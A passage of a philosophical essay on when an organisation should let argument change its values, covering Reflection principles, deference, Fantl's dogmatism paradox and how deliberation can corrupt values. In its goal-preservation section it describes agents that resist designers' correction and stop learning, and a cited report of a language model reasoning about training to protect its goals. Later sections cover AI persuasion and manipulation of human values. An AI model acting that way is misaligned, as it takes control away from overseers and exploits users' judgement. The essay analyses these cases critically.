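Here U₀(A) is the value she now gives A, u₁ and u₂ are the values she will give the two variants, and q is the probability that A, if she did it, would turn out to be variant 1. E is the average over everything she thinks refinement might reveal. In other words, she already values A as highly as she expects to after thinking about it. If she expected A to look better on reflection, she should value it more now. London and Mohseni also require her to think the two variants might differ in value.

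Given these conditions, someone who refines her best available act can expect her best option afterwards to be strictly better than her best option before. Before refinement, she gets a weighted average of two different values, with some weight on each. Afterwards, she can pick the larger value, which is always greater than that average.

Suppose the foundation's best option is a grant for better hen housing, worth 10, and the directors have never asked what "better" means. Their critics get them to distinguish nest boxes from extra floor space, which the grant was equally likely to fund. The directors find that they value nest boxes at 14 and floor space at 6. The original grant is still worth 10 on average, but they can now require that it fund nest boxes and get 14. If they had thought beforehand that they were equally likely to reach this result or to value both variants at 10, they could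 have expected the grant to be worth 12 after deliberation.

Refinement takes time, so London and Mohseni also give a rule for when to stop. They assume that every round costs the same and that the expected gain shrinks towards zero with each round. One should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. If the gains are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and each round costs 1.5, the directors should do two rounds, for a net gain of 3. If each round costs 5, they should not start.

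This rule is less useful if gains do not shrink steadily, and in moral argument they may not. A month spent agreeing on what suffering is might achieve little by itself but make the next month much more productive. If the expected gains were 0.5 from the first round and 4 from the second, directors who looked only one round ahead would not start, although the two rounds together would bring 4.5 at a cost of 3.

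Refinement can also help when a person's values conflict. London and Mohseni consider someone committed to both compassion and honesty, whose options each favour one over the other. She might discover a version of one option that is better on both counts, and would then not need to decide how much honesty a given amount of compassion is worth. The theorem establishes only that this has some chance of happening if she thinks such a version is possible. For example, directors who cannot weigh hens against children might find that plant-based school meals do more for both than any option they had considered.

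The same reasoning applies to opponents. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. London and Mohseni show that if one player refines an act, and both think it possible that their interests will turn out not to be exactly opposed, then the expected total payoff rises above zero in the best equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning alone). Their proof assumes that good news for one player does not tend to be bad news for the other. That assumption fails in chess and poker, and perhaps also between the foundation and some of its critics. In bargaining, the gains are greatest when the parties want different things. If the arborist cares only about an orange's seeds and the baker only about its rind, both get twice what they would from half an orange each. The foundation and its critics could therefore gain from talking even if neither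 changes its values.

London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, and say that the changes they model come from "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". The theorem covers directors who work out what better housing means, and Clara, who made her idea of honesty more exact. Larger changes fall outside it, such as those of Anna, who came to think that animals matter in themselves, and Smith's libertarian, who became a social democrat, and the foundation's critics are hoping for a change that large.

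Even for refinement, the theorem assumes that people's later valuations are correct. Suppose that nest boxes are the better option, but a persuasive critic leads the directors to value floor space at 14 and nest boxes at 6. They will insist on floor space and do worse than if they had left the grant vague. They could not detect the mistake by checking the Refinement Reflection Principle, because the average is still 10. The directors therefore also need a reason to trust the valuations they will hold after the debate.

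### When to trust a later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that rational people trust their later opinions in a precise sense. His principle, which he calls Reflection, is

P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x

If a person supposes that she will later give a claim a probability of x, then on that supposition she should give it x now. Her present confidence should therefore equal the average of the levels of confidence she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Directors who are 80% confident in a claim might think they are equally likely to finish the year at 95% or at 65%. But if they are sure they will finish at 60%, they should be at 60% already.

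The Reflection principle allows the directors to think their confidence will probably fall, provided the average of their possible future confidence levels, weighted by probability, equals their current confidence. If they are 80% confident now, for example, they can expect an 80% chance of falling to 77.5% and a 20% chance of rising to 90%, because these average out to 80%. They cannot remain 80% confident while expecting a lower average unless they have some reason to distrust their later selves.

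Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, argues that a present opinion must at least lie within the range of opinions one might later come to hold. His example is a weather forecaster, Piero, who announces a 50% chance of rain at six in the evening, although his own procedures guarantee that his morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast, since it lies outside the range of forecasts he could make in the morning.

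Ulysses seems to be an exception to Reflection, the principle that one should adopt now the beliefs one expects to hold later. He believes that steering towards the rocks would be a disaster, but he expects that when he hears the sirens he will believe it leads to peace and happiness. Reflection seems to tell him to believe that now. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) discusses a similar example from David Christensen, about a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take the drug should not conclude that she can fly.

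Van Fraassen replies that Reflection does not apply to someone who repeats what a hypnotist or torturer has dictated, because she is not expressing opinions of her own. He adds that someone who will still be in control of her mind should respond to a predicted change by resolving to change her mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to become materialists, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Now that she knows about the danger, she should take care to avoid it, rather than predict her conversion as she might predict grey hair.

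The directors would do well to make the same resolution, but they can't learn much about k from it, because people who resolve to reason well often fail to. Briggs points out that the counterexamples hold even if nobody takes the drug. A person only has to think that something of the kind might happen to her, and admitting that one is fallible is hardly irrational.

Briggs therefore restricts the principle. According to Qualified Reflection, a person should treat her later opinion as Reflection says if she is certain that she will update by conditionalisation and that the evidence she updates on will be true. (Briggs also makes some idealising assumptions, such as that the person knows her present opinions.) Ulysses cannot be certain that he will respond to evidence properly, so he has no obligation to agree with the opinions he will have while listening to the sirens.

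One of Briggs's examples is closer to the foundation's case. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and she is 90% confident that studying there would make her believe in God. Whether this prospect counts as evidence that God exists depends on how she thinks it would come about. She should ignore it if the university would ruin her standards of reasoning, trust her future self if it would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, and trust her future self partly if it would do some of each. The directors can ask which of these effects a year with their critics would have on them.

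Qualified Reflection sometimes requires people to change their minds before they get new evidence. Briggs considers a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position develop justified doubts within three months. If she expects the evidence to be true and not misleading, Briggs says, she should doubt her discovery now. Similarly, if the directors knew that most founders of charities developed well-founded doubts about their original cause, they should lower p before hearing from the critics.

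Hardly anyone can be certain of reasoning perfectly for a year. For everyone else Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Cr₀ and Cr₁ are the person's present and later degrees of confidence, and Dᵣ is the amount by which she expects a later confidence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. Suppose your friend Persi will tell you how a coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and he is so eloquent that you will end up certain of whatever he says. If he doesn't know, he will guess and be right half the time. So if he says heads, the chance of heads is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. Your later confidence will be 1, so Dᵣ is 0.05, and you should now be 95% confident that whatever he makes you certain of will be true.

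The directors can apply this to themselves. With the model's original numbers, a change of values has a 0.6 probability of being a correction, but people who change their values are usually more confident than that. If the directors expect to be 95% sure of any new ranking they adopt, then Dᵣ is 0.35, and they should now give such a ranking only a 60% chance of being right. If k were 0.1 instead of 0.05, that chance would be only about 43%, and a change would more likely be a mistake than a correction.

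### Letting a later self decide

The budget clause requires the directors not only to agree with their later selves but also to let them make a decision. Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, reports a result by Simon Huttegger that connects the two. A person expects a change of opinion to improve her decisions, whatever they are about, if and only if she satisfies Reflection towards the opinions she will then have. The result assumes that her later self will be certain what its own opinions are.

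People whose judgement is worth trusting often have doubts about it. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert modest if she is not certain that her opinions are the ones that deserve deference. They point out that nobody can satisfy Reflection towards an expert who might be modest. If you suppose that a particular set of opinions is the expert's, you must be certain, under that supposition, that those opinions are the expert's. A modest expert with those opinions is not certain of this, so you can't match all her opinions in the way Reflection requires.

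Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means being willing to give her power of attorney. You defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather act on her probabilities than on your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

X is any quantity, E(X) is the expert's estimate of it, and E_π is your own estimate. Your estimate of X, supposing that the expert's is at least t, should also be at least t. For example, suppose you think a and b are equally likely. If a is true, the expert is 90% confident of a, and if b is true, she is 80% confident of b. Although she is never certain, you should be willing to let her bet for you. If she instead gave 80% to whichever possibility was false, you should not let her bet for you.

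It matters that X can be any quantity, not just the truth of a claim. Dorst and colleagues describe someone who gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. She trusts the expert about every proposition, in the sense that if she learned the expert had at least a certain level of confidence in it, she would have at least that much too. She is then offered a bet that pays 29 if the first possibility is true, but loses 3 if the second is and 13 if the third is. By her own probabilities she expects to lose 0.26, yet the bet has a positive expected payoff under every opinion she thinks the expert might hold. So even if the directors would trust their later selves on each yes-or-no question about hens, they might still have reason not to trust them with the budget.

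Trust can also cover some subjects and not others. The essay *local trust* observes that people should listen to the National Weather Service about rain but ignore it if it starts predicting the price of Nvidia shares. In another example, you think there is a 40% chance of rain, and Alice is a slightly overconfident forecaster. If you learned that she was at least 75% confident of rain, you would be 75% confident too, but if you learned that she was exactly 75% confident, you would go only to 70%. You should let her bet for you if you have to decide before hearing her forecast, but if you can hear it first, you will do better by combining it with what you already know.

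The budget clause makes the directors decide before they hear the forecast. They could reasonably sign it even if they expected their later selves to be somewhat overconfident. But they can't plan to hear the conclusion first and then correct for overconfidence, because by then their later selves would be making the correction.

### From beliefs to values

In all these results about trust, the later self or expert supplies only probabilities. Dorst and colleagues measure a decision's outcome by its value to the person who delegated it. Their expert knows more than that person but has the same values. If a later board had come to care about schools instead of animals, Total Trust would give directors who care only about animals no reason to let it decide, even if all its estimates were better than the present board's.

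Van Fraassen states a version of his principle for values. In his example, a boy named Pierino trades blocks and marbles. Today one block is worth three marbles to him, but he knows that in a year one marble will be worth three blocks to him. He is willing to sell three marbles for one block now and to buy three marbles back for nine blocks next year, which would leave him with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen infers that Pierino's present valuation should lie within the range of valuations he might later have.

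The example shows that a predictable change in values can lead to a loss, but not which values are mistaken. Pierino could avoid the loss by adopting next year's valuation now or by making sure he keeps today's. Van Fraassen no longer relies on such arguments because he thinks they may rest on an oversimplified theory of decision. London and Mohseni cite Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's related rule that rational people should not expect their preference rankings to change as they become aware of new possibilities. This rule is reasonable for someone working out what she already wants, but if it applied to every change of values, an eight-year-old who expected to lose interest in marbles would have to lose interest today.

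Principles about belief apply to a value only if the person who holds it treats it as an opinion that could be true or false. Directors who want whatever is best can substitute "animals should come first" for A, and Reflection and its qualified forms then apply just as they do to claims about rain. These directors need some account of what would make the claim true, such as moral facts or their own idealised values. Gloor's policy of deferring to reflection then looks much like van Fraassen's principle, and it needs Briggs's exceptions, since nobody should defer to a process that she expects to distort her judgement. Directors who care only about animals have no such claim to be wrong about. For them, learning that they will one day prefer schools is like Ulysses learning that he will one day steer for the rocks. Where the directors' values are under-defined, there is not yet an answer for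 their later selves to be better informed about.

Anyone can compare Piero's forecasts with the weather on a hundred mornings. Even directors who treat their values as opinions can't check their moral conclusions this way, so they have no direct means of finding out whether Dᵣ is 0.05 or 0.35.

The directors could get some indirect evidence by trying the debate on factual questions whose answers someone else knows. Suppose they debated forty such questions with the same critics, in the same format, and started with the right answer to thirty. If they corrected three of their ten mistakes and abandoned three of their thirty right answers, c would be 0.3 and k would be 0.1. With p at 0.8, that gives a gain of 0.06 against a loss of 0.08, so they should turn down the full debate or change its format. Forty questions are too few for an exact estimate, and people may well reason differently about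 a cause they love than about factual questions. But a format that often leads the directors to abandon correct factual beliefs is unlikely to be safer for their values.

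## When refusing to be moved by an argument is justified

The directors would not need to estimate c or k if they decided in advance that no argument about values would move them. There are two serious arguments for this policy, though most people would call it dogmatism. The first is that losing the values the directors hold now looks like a loss by those same values. The second is that someone who knows a claim is true also knows that any argument against it has a false conclusion.

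### Protecting present goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because its future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still hold it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. Each agent has a utility function, which gives what happens at each step a score from 0 to 1, and can replace that function with another.

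Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the top score. Suppose the program averages 0.5 per step while it plays to win, and would average 0.1 by the same standard if it no longer played to win. Suppose also that each step counts for 10% less than the one before, so a constant score of s is worth s/(1 − 0.9) = 10s in total.

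A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It values typing the command at 10 and not typing it at 5, so it types the command. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function but wrongly predicts that it will go on playing as it does now. It values both choices at 5, so it may rewrite itself by accident. A realistic agent also scores the future by its present function, but it correctly predicts how its altered self would play. It values typing the command at 1 and not typing it at 5, so it refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only change itself in ways that serve its original function equally well, such as speeding up its computations.

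Directors can reason like any of these agents. One who asks only whether she will be happy with her new values is like the hedonistic agent. She could not object to the brainwashing in Carlsmith's example, because its victim later approves of it. One who signs the budget clause assuming she will always want to fund animals is like the ignorant agent. One who cares only about animals, and sees that a converted board would fund schools, is like the realistic agent and has the same reason to refuse. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, written for the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models, apparently to protect goals it thinks its developers want.

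The argument is valid, but it evaluates every proposed change to the utility function by the present utility function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. They measure performance by the original function, "tacitly assuming" that it captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, they write, the designers may try to correct it, and a realistic agent will resist them. If the designers have built the agent to learn better values over time, it will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

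The same reasoning would justify keeping whatever values an actor starts with. Suppose the foundation's founders had once cared only about cats and dogs, and an argument had persuaded them to care about hens. By their original standard, that argument did harm and they should have avoided it. The present directors presumably disagree, so it is awkward for them to use the same standard against their own critics.

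Directors who want whatever is best can revise their ranking of causes without changing their goal, because the ranking is an estimate of what is best. Similarly, in Everitt and colleagues' model, a program that plays differently as it gains experience does not count as modifying itself, as long as it follows the same learning rule throughout. Directors with this goal have a reason to protect their willingness to follow good arguments, since doing so helps preserve the goal. They should resist anything that would leave them pleased with their views and uninterested in whether those views are right.

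None of this gives directors who care only about animals a reason to take part, but they might notice that the model is far from their situation. Its agents know exactly what each modification will do, which no board can know about a year of argument. The model also leaves out changes that come from outside the agent, such as new staff, habit and the wishes of donors. These can change a foundation's values whether or not it holds a debate, so refusing to debate removes only one of the threats.

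### The dogmatism paradox

The argument from knowledge does not depend on what the directors want. It comes from a puzzle that philosophers credit to Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman:

1. I know that a certain claim is true.
2. If the claim is true, any argument against it is misleading, because its conclusion is false.
3. So I know that any argument against the claim is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
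5. So I should disregard every argument against the claim.

Each step looks reasonable, yet the conclusion seems to let anyone who knows something ignore all further evidence about it. The standard solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, gives the example of people's knowledge that George Washington was the first president of the United States. If large numbers of respected historians announced that this was a hoax, people would stop knowing it, the first step would no longer be true of them, and they should lower their confidence.

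Fantl accepts this solution, but he also accepts the paradox's conclusion for as long as a person still has the knowledge. Until the historians speak, someone who knows about Washington should be unwilling to let their testimony change her mind. Once the testimony has destroyed her knowledge, she should no longer be unwilling. The uncomfortable consequence is that she can keep her knowledge by never hearing the testimony. If the directors knew that animals should come first, they could cancel the meeting with the one critic whose evidence would have destroyed that knowledge, and Fantl's principles would often support them.

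He defends the conclusion in three steps. He first argues that people can sometimes know a controversial claim even when they face a counter-argument they cannot fault. Next, he holds that if you know a fact, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, for example, you should not drink from it. If it contains petrol but all your evidence suggests gin, there is a sense in which you should drink. Finally, he says that in ordinary situations the fact that an argument is misleading is a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion. He points out in his reply to critics that you might ask someone how she knows an argument is misleading, but if it is misleading, you would hardly ask why she is disregarding it.

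Some philosophers reject the second step because knowledge does not always seem enough to act on. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon knows that a patient's left kidney has to come out, but she should still check the records before she operates. Fantl replies that the surgeon may take what she knows into account, but that it is not a decisive reason if the risk of a mistake outweighs it. He adds that higher stakes may make knowledge harder to acquire. On that view, directors who know enough about animals to choose between two small grants might not know enough to stake their whole budget.

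Fantl sets a demanding standard for open-mindedness. An open-minded person must be willing to lower her confidence, must not let prejudice, wishful thinking or fear stop an argument from persuading her, and must not unreasonably break the ordinary rules of inquiry, for example by getting all her news from sources with one political agenda. Someone can therefore be fair, careful and well read but still closed-minded because she is unwilling to be moved, and Fantl thinks this unwillingness is sometimes right.

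### Arguments an amateur cannot fault

Fantl argues that amateurs can sometimes keep their knowledge more easily than experts can when neither can find a flaw in an argument against it. His reason is that surprising evidence counts for more than unsurprising evidence. A statistician can usually find the flaw in a bad statistical argument, so when she can't, that is evidence that the argument is good. Someone who has never studied statistics would expect to be stumped whether the argument was good or bad, so being stumped is weaker evidence for him.

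Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose an expert and an amateur are each 95% confident of a claim. If the claim is false, an argument against it will look flawless to either of them 90% of the time. If the claim is true, the argument will look flawless to the expert 10% of the time and to the amateur 80% of the time. When the expert meets an argument she can't fault, her confidence should fall to

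(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

The amateur's confidence should fall only to about 0.94.

The amateur therefore has good reason to lower her confidence only slightly, which may well leave her knowledge intact. But Fantl thinks she need not lower it at all, and small reductions add up. If she met twenty arguments like this, and each was independent evidence, her confidence should fall from 95% to about 64%, but it would stay at 95% if she dismissed each one because it was weak. The arguments would probably not be fully independent, since the same lack of training might explain why she couldn't fault any of them. Still, a year with one's best critics is likely to produce more than one good argument.

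It is also likely to make amateurs more like experts. Fantl advises academic writers to present the opposing case fully, partly because this trains readers to judge the arguments on both sides. A reader with that training who still can't find a flaw in the writer's argument will find it harder to dismiss the writer and keep her own knowledge. Good critics would train the directors in the same way. With the numbers above, untrained directors who were 80% confident would drop to 78% after meeting one argument they could not fault. If they could judge such arguments as well as the expert, they would drop to 31%.

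Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that people can dismiss some arguments they cannot fault, but he thinks their background knowledge entitles them to do so, not their ignorance. Suppose you read an article by tobacco industry scientists who argue that nobody has shown that smoking causes cancer. Even if you can't see where they go wrong, you can dismiss the article because you know that informed observers agree smoking causes cancer, and that the scientists' funding gives them a reason to be biased.

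Fantl thinks an amateur can manage with less, because a claim can feel so obvious to her that she knows it. Ballantyne objects that a sense of obviousness is reliable only if it has been trained on enough of the relevant evidence. An amateur's sense of an esoteric subject hasn't been, so if she is right, it is by luck. He also imagines an amateur who realises that experts who couldn't fault the argument would have to change their minds at least a little, and that she can keep her own view only because she never did the work to become an expert. Ballantyne doubts that this should comfort her.

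Fantl answers that an amateur can have other support for her beliefs. Most people have never studied astronomy but know that the Earth goes round the Sun. A thoughtful amateur can also recognize that even a bad argument would look worrying to her in a field she doesn't understand. Since she still knows that its conclusion is false, she can presume that an expert could find the flaw. Fantl concedes that she may lose that knowledge if she learns that an expert tried and failed.

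Given that concession, the foundation's directors would need to ask people who share their view but understand the subject better whether they can answer the critics. The directors can use the answer if those people have one, but otherwise the amateurs' defence no longer works.

### Whether anyone knows a contested value

The reader of the tobacco article can rely on a consensus among experts, but there is usually no such consensus on contested values. Philosophers who have spent their careers studying how much animals matter still disagree. If the directors know that their ranking is right, they must know it some other way, perhaps because it seems obvious.

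Some moral claims are probably obvious enough to know even when one cannot answer an argument against them. A person in a slave-owning society could surely know that slavery was wrong, even if she could not answer her neighbours' clever defence of it. She would have been right not to let them wear her down. This is the best kind of case for Fantl, because the claim was controversial and she could still know it.

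But he does not treat all his controversial opinions this way. In his book he says he thinks he knows that sexual orientation is morally neutral, but does not think he knows that a particular rise in the minimum wage will not raise unemployment. The directors can also separate what they think they know from what they only believe, and they do not claim to know that the ranking their critics dispute is correct.

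Whether anyone can know the ranking is true also depends on what would make it true. If there are moral facts, the directors could in principle know that animals should come first, just as the woman in the slave-owning society knew that slavery was wrong. If simple subjectivism is true, they can know that they prefer to put animals first, but an argument that changes this preference hasn't misled them about anything, so the paradox gives them no reason to disregard the argument.

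If the right ranking is the one in a person's idealised values, they could justifiably dismiss an argument about it only if they knew how their own reflection would turn out. An argument they have studied for months and find compelling at every step is already a small sample of that reflection. That makes it harder to dismiss than an argument about whether Washington was president, because the facts about Washington do not depend on what anyone finds compelling.

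Someone who knows that a contested value is right may be unable to tell that she knows it. Ballantyne points out that anyone with doubts about whether she knows will struggle to tell when Fantl's principle applies. Fantl replies that true principles are often easy to misapply. It is true that you can safely serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, even if a cook who is wrong about the ingredients makes somebody ill. But a cook can check the label, while the directors have no such check on their convictions, and a mistaken conviction can feel as certain as knowledge.

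Fantl accepts that, on his view, people who are mistaken through no fault of their own can be right to ignore a correct argument. He considers someone whose evidence is excellent but misleading because an evil demon has deceived her about the whole world. If a stranger offers her a correct proof that she has no hands, she will ignore it, and Fantl says she will be right to, even though listening might be her only way to discover the truth.

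An actor choosing a policy has to take such people into account, because she may be one of them. Suppose a hundred advocates all feel certain that their values are right, and seventy of them are. If they all refuse to be moved, thirty stay wrong. If they all deliberate, with c at 0.3 and k at 0.05 as before, deliberation corrects nine and corrupts three or four. If ninety were right, it would correct three and corrupt four or five, so refusing would be the better policy. The directors therefore need to know how often people who feel as certain as they do are right.

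Fantl begins his book with a passage from Bertrand Russell, who grants that open-mindedness has limits in theory but would almost always recommend it in practice, because people have too little of it. Russell's advice suits advocates whose certainty is a poor guide to the truth, but it suits the woman in the slave-owning society less well. An advocate may reasonably refuse to be moved on the few moral claims she has strong grounds to think she knows, but a ranking of good causes will rarely be one of them.

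### What closed advocates owe the people they argue with

An advocate who is closed-minded for good reasons may still want to change other people's minds. Fantl thinks this is hard to do honestly, as his reply to McCormick about the QAnon friend showed. He also discusses the Listening Project, which tries to change attitudes through patient, non-judgemental questions. Its founder, Herb Walters, talked to a man called Jeff, who said his Black neighbours did not want to work. Walters asked whether he knew any who were trying to get off welfare. Jeff thought of a woman he had let use his phone to arrange job interviews, and he began to question the stereotype.

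Jeff changed his mind for a good reason, which came from his own experience. Fantl objects that Walters seemed to want to learn from Jeff about the causes of poverty, when Walters already had a view and hoped to persuade Jeff of it. If Jeff had known this, he would have been on his guard.

Fantl compares an advocate who hides her closed mind to an estate agent who does not tell buyers that the sellers are avowed Nazis. The buyers might reasonably walk away if they knew, and the agent keeps quiet to stop them. In Fantl's view, the advocate does the same to the people she argues with. He doesn't think people must always disclose their motives. He has no complaint about someone who asks the way to a restaurant without mentioning that he only wants to see its sign, which he remembers from childhood, because the person giving directions would not care.

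McCormick thinks this gives too much weight to reticence. Someone worried about a friend's heroin use does not have to pretend that she might come to see its benefits. To decide when silence treats a person merely as a means, McCormick uses the philosopher Rae Langton's test of whether that person could share your goal. If you bake a cake with a friend because she is the better cook, and she knows this and enjoys baking, she shares your goal. But she can't share it if you secretly want the cake to help you seduce her boyfriend.

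The friend in McCormick's QAnon example might pass this test, but the foundation's critics would probably not. They would be giving up a year in the hope of changing the budget. If the directors had privately decided that nothing would change it, and wanted the debate only to win over the audience, the critics could hardly share that goal. The budget clause would make this worse, because it is a public promise that arguments can redirect the money.

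A formal debate without such a clause would be more honest. Fantl says that everybody in a debate or classroom understands that people are playing roles, so nobody should infer from a debater's polite nods that she is ready to change her mind. Closed-minded directors could therefore argue their side in a staged debate without deceiving anyone who knew the conventions, though the debate would no longer correct the directors' mistakes.

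Outside settings like these, the directors could say they are not open to persuasion. Fantl imagines an advocate who begins, "Now, you know what I think about this, right?" and then offers to talk it through in case the other person changes his mind. This removes the deception, but Fantl expects it to persuade few people, especially if the advocate can't find anything wrong with the other side's evidence. McCormick also says there is much empirical evidence that being upfront about a closed mind is ineffective.

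She recommends a less direct approach. Telling people that a spider is harmless does not always stop them fearing it, and she thinks beliefs tied to someone's identity are similar. Making people feel secure and understanding how they came to their beliefs may help more than presenting facts. Fantl agrees that this sometimes works, but it can also sound condescending. When he was a teenager, his parents told him that he held certain views only because he was young, which did not change his mind. Critics who have spent months preparing their arguments are unlikely to accept an interest in why they hold their beliefs as a reply to those arguments.

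Advocates who openly refuse to change their minds also lose a way of persuading onlookers. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the foundation's ranking is right, and the directors keep it after a year of open debate. With c at 0.3 and k at 0.05, directors would keep a right ranking 95% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time, so the outsider should now be about 58% confident in the ranking. If the directors had announced beforehand that nothing would change their minds, they would have kept the ranking either way, and the outsider's confidence should stay at 50%.

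## How deliberation can corrupt values

Directors who stay open to argument accept some chance k of losing a correct ranking. The earlier examples guessed that k is 5%. To judge whether that guess is too low, directors need to know what could cause this loss. A clever critic is the most obvious threat, but a helpful adviser could unintentionally do as much harm, and so could a year of pleasant dinners with people who fund schools.

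### Arguments that look better than they are

An argument that the directors can't fault becomes much weaker evidence once someone has gone searching for arguments that look flawless.

Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has a 2% chance of looking flawless to the directors, and an argument for a true conclusion has a 20% chance. If a critic of their ranking brings the first argument he thinks of and they can't fault it, their confidence in the ranking should fall from 80% to about 29%. Now suppose he has privately tested 200 independent arguments on people like them and brings the one that worked best. He had a 98% chance of finding at least one that looks flawless even if his conclusion is false, so hearing the same argument should hardly change their confidence.

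Conversational AI has made it easier to search for the replies most likely to persuade someone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which people discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. In some versions, the model drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The average version moved them 9.4 points more than a control group, in conversations of about nine minutes. The most persuasive combination of methods would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

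The models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims. Telling a model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to use moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own moral values, worked less well than the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

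More deliberation helps against such arguments if the directors spend the time checking. They can look up a claim about food companies, but not how much a hen's pain counts. On that kind of question, an extra month gives the directors more time to find the flaw and their critics more time to find a more persuasive argument. A strong feeling that a conclusion is monstrous can serve as a rough check, for instance when a theory of society implies that a whole class of people has to die. But that feeling can mislead, since many people once had it about letting women vote.

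### Advisers who mean well

Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) and the discussion that followed it distinguish two ways in which AI could corrupt human values, the first of which involves no intent to harm. Dai starts from adversarial examples, inputs that make an AI system fail badly, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels that an otherwise reliable system mislabels. He expects human moral judgement to have similar weak spots, because it may make sense only in a narrow range of situations and give almost random answers outside it. An AI that sincerely wanted to help people work out their values might try many options and arguments on them and keep whatever they endorsed. This would amount to a search for weak spots, much like that of the critic with 200 arguments, and could produce a moral argument that is wrong but nearly irresistible. The AI might also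 give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could keep up.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah is more hopeful. He thinks that overseers who care about getting philosophy right will tell their AI about this danger, and that an AI that accepts their guidance will try to avoid it. Wei Dai replies that such an AI would have to ask people about whatever it was unsure of, and that the questions themselves might corrupt those people's values. For example, if somebody asks the directors every week how many school places a hen house is worth, they may start to see every grant as a trade against children, whatever answer they give.

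Shah suggests that the AI could help develop a theory of how corruption happens and hold back its riskier questions until that theory is ready. Wei Dai doubts that AI will be much help with this if people have made little progress on their own, because telling good arguments from merely persuasive ones is itself a philosophical problem. He also points out that AI companies compete for customers, many of whom will not want an adviser that is careful with their values.

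In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for users who handed their moral judgement over to it. They counted a case as severe if, for example, someone trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations were severe. They found no case in which a user had demonstrably made a value judgement that was not her own, but they could have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation.

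Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions than to the average conversation. Developers often train assistants on ratings like these, so the training can reward whatever people endorse at the moment, which is a mild form of what Wei Dai fears. However, when the assistant risked distorting a user's picture of reality, it was most often by validating a belief the user already held. An adviser like that is more likely to reassure the directors about a wrong ranking than to talk them out of a right one.

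This kind of corruption is hard to notice because it feels like good advice. More discussion with the same adviser probably makes it worse, since each round gives the adviser another chance to find weaknesses in the person's judgement. Talking to someone the adviser has had no chance to study could help.

### Rivals who intend it

The second problem is that people could deliberately use their AI to change other people's values for their own benefit. This would be a form of capture, in which an influence changes someone's values by bypassing or exploiting her judgement, usually to serve someone else's ends.

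Wei Dai thinks the attacker has the advantage. It is easy to measure whether a target has accepted the new values, so an AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error, whereas a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. The target could cut off all outside contact, but she would lose her chances of moral improvement. That loss is small for someone who is sure of a simple set of values but large for someone who suspects her values are mistaken, so the people most willing to deliberate would also be the easiest to attack. Shah sees this as mainly an incentive problem and would look to policy to solve it, while Wei Dai would work on both policy and technical defences.

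So far, hidden persuasion by chatbots looks weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point of support in a hypothetical vote. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

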